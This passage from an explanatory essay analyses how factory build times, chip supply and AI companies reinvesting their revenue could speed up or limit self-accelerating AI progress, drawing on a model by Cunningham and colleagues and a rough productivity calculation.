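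These delays also affect the predicted singularity, because Ord's result requires cycle times to approach zero, and the time needed to build a factory will not. The software loop might still run very fast, but it would depend more and more on its own returns. If r is below 1, the loop needs help from hardware to pass the threshold, so the speed of building new computers would limit the acceleration.

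Money can flow back into computing sooner than this suggests, because a single company can grow much faster than the economy. Cunningham and colleagues point out that output in their model can represent one AI company's revenue instead of GDP. A company with better AI models earns more revenue, which it can spend on chips to train still better ones. It can get those chips without waiting for new factories if it outbids other customers.

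A rough calculation shows how much the difference between GDP and revenue could matter. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, with computing power fixed, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, raised research productivity by 15 per cent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If researchers became four times as productive over that period, which is probably an overestimate, each point raised productivity by only about 9 per cent, roughly 0.6 of the increase needed.

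Their formula adds the economic loops to this figure, so those loops would have to supply the other 0.4. If they worked only by paying for larger training runs, each point on the index would have to raise output by 6 or 7 per cent. Over 16 points, output would almost triple. GDP has not grown nearly that much, but AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. Some of that growth had other causes, such as wider adoption of existing models, and the companies have paid for much of their computing power with investors' money. Still, the financial loop may already be strong for individual companies while it remains very weak for the economy as a whole.

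But a company cannot outgrow the economy for long. As AI companies take a larger share of the world's chips and electricity, they can no longer expand by outbidding other buyers, so their growth depends on how fast suppliers build new capacity. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI investment could "run out of GDP" if productivity in the rest of the economy rises too slowly to pay for it.
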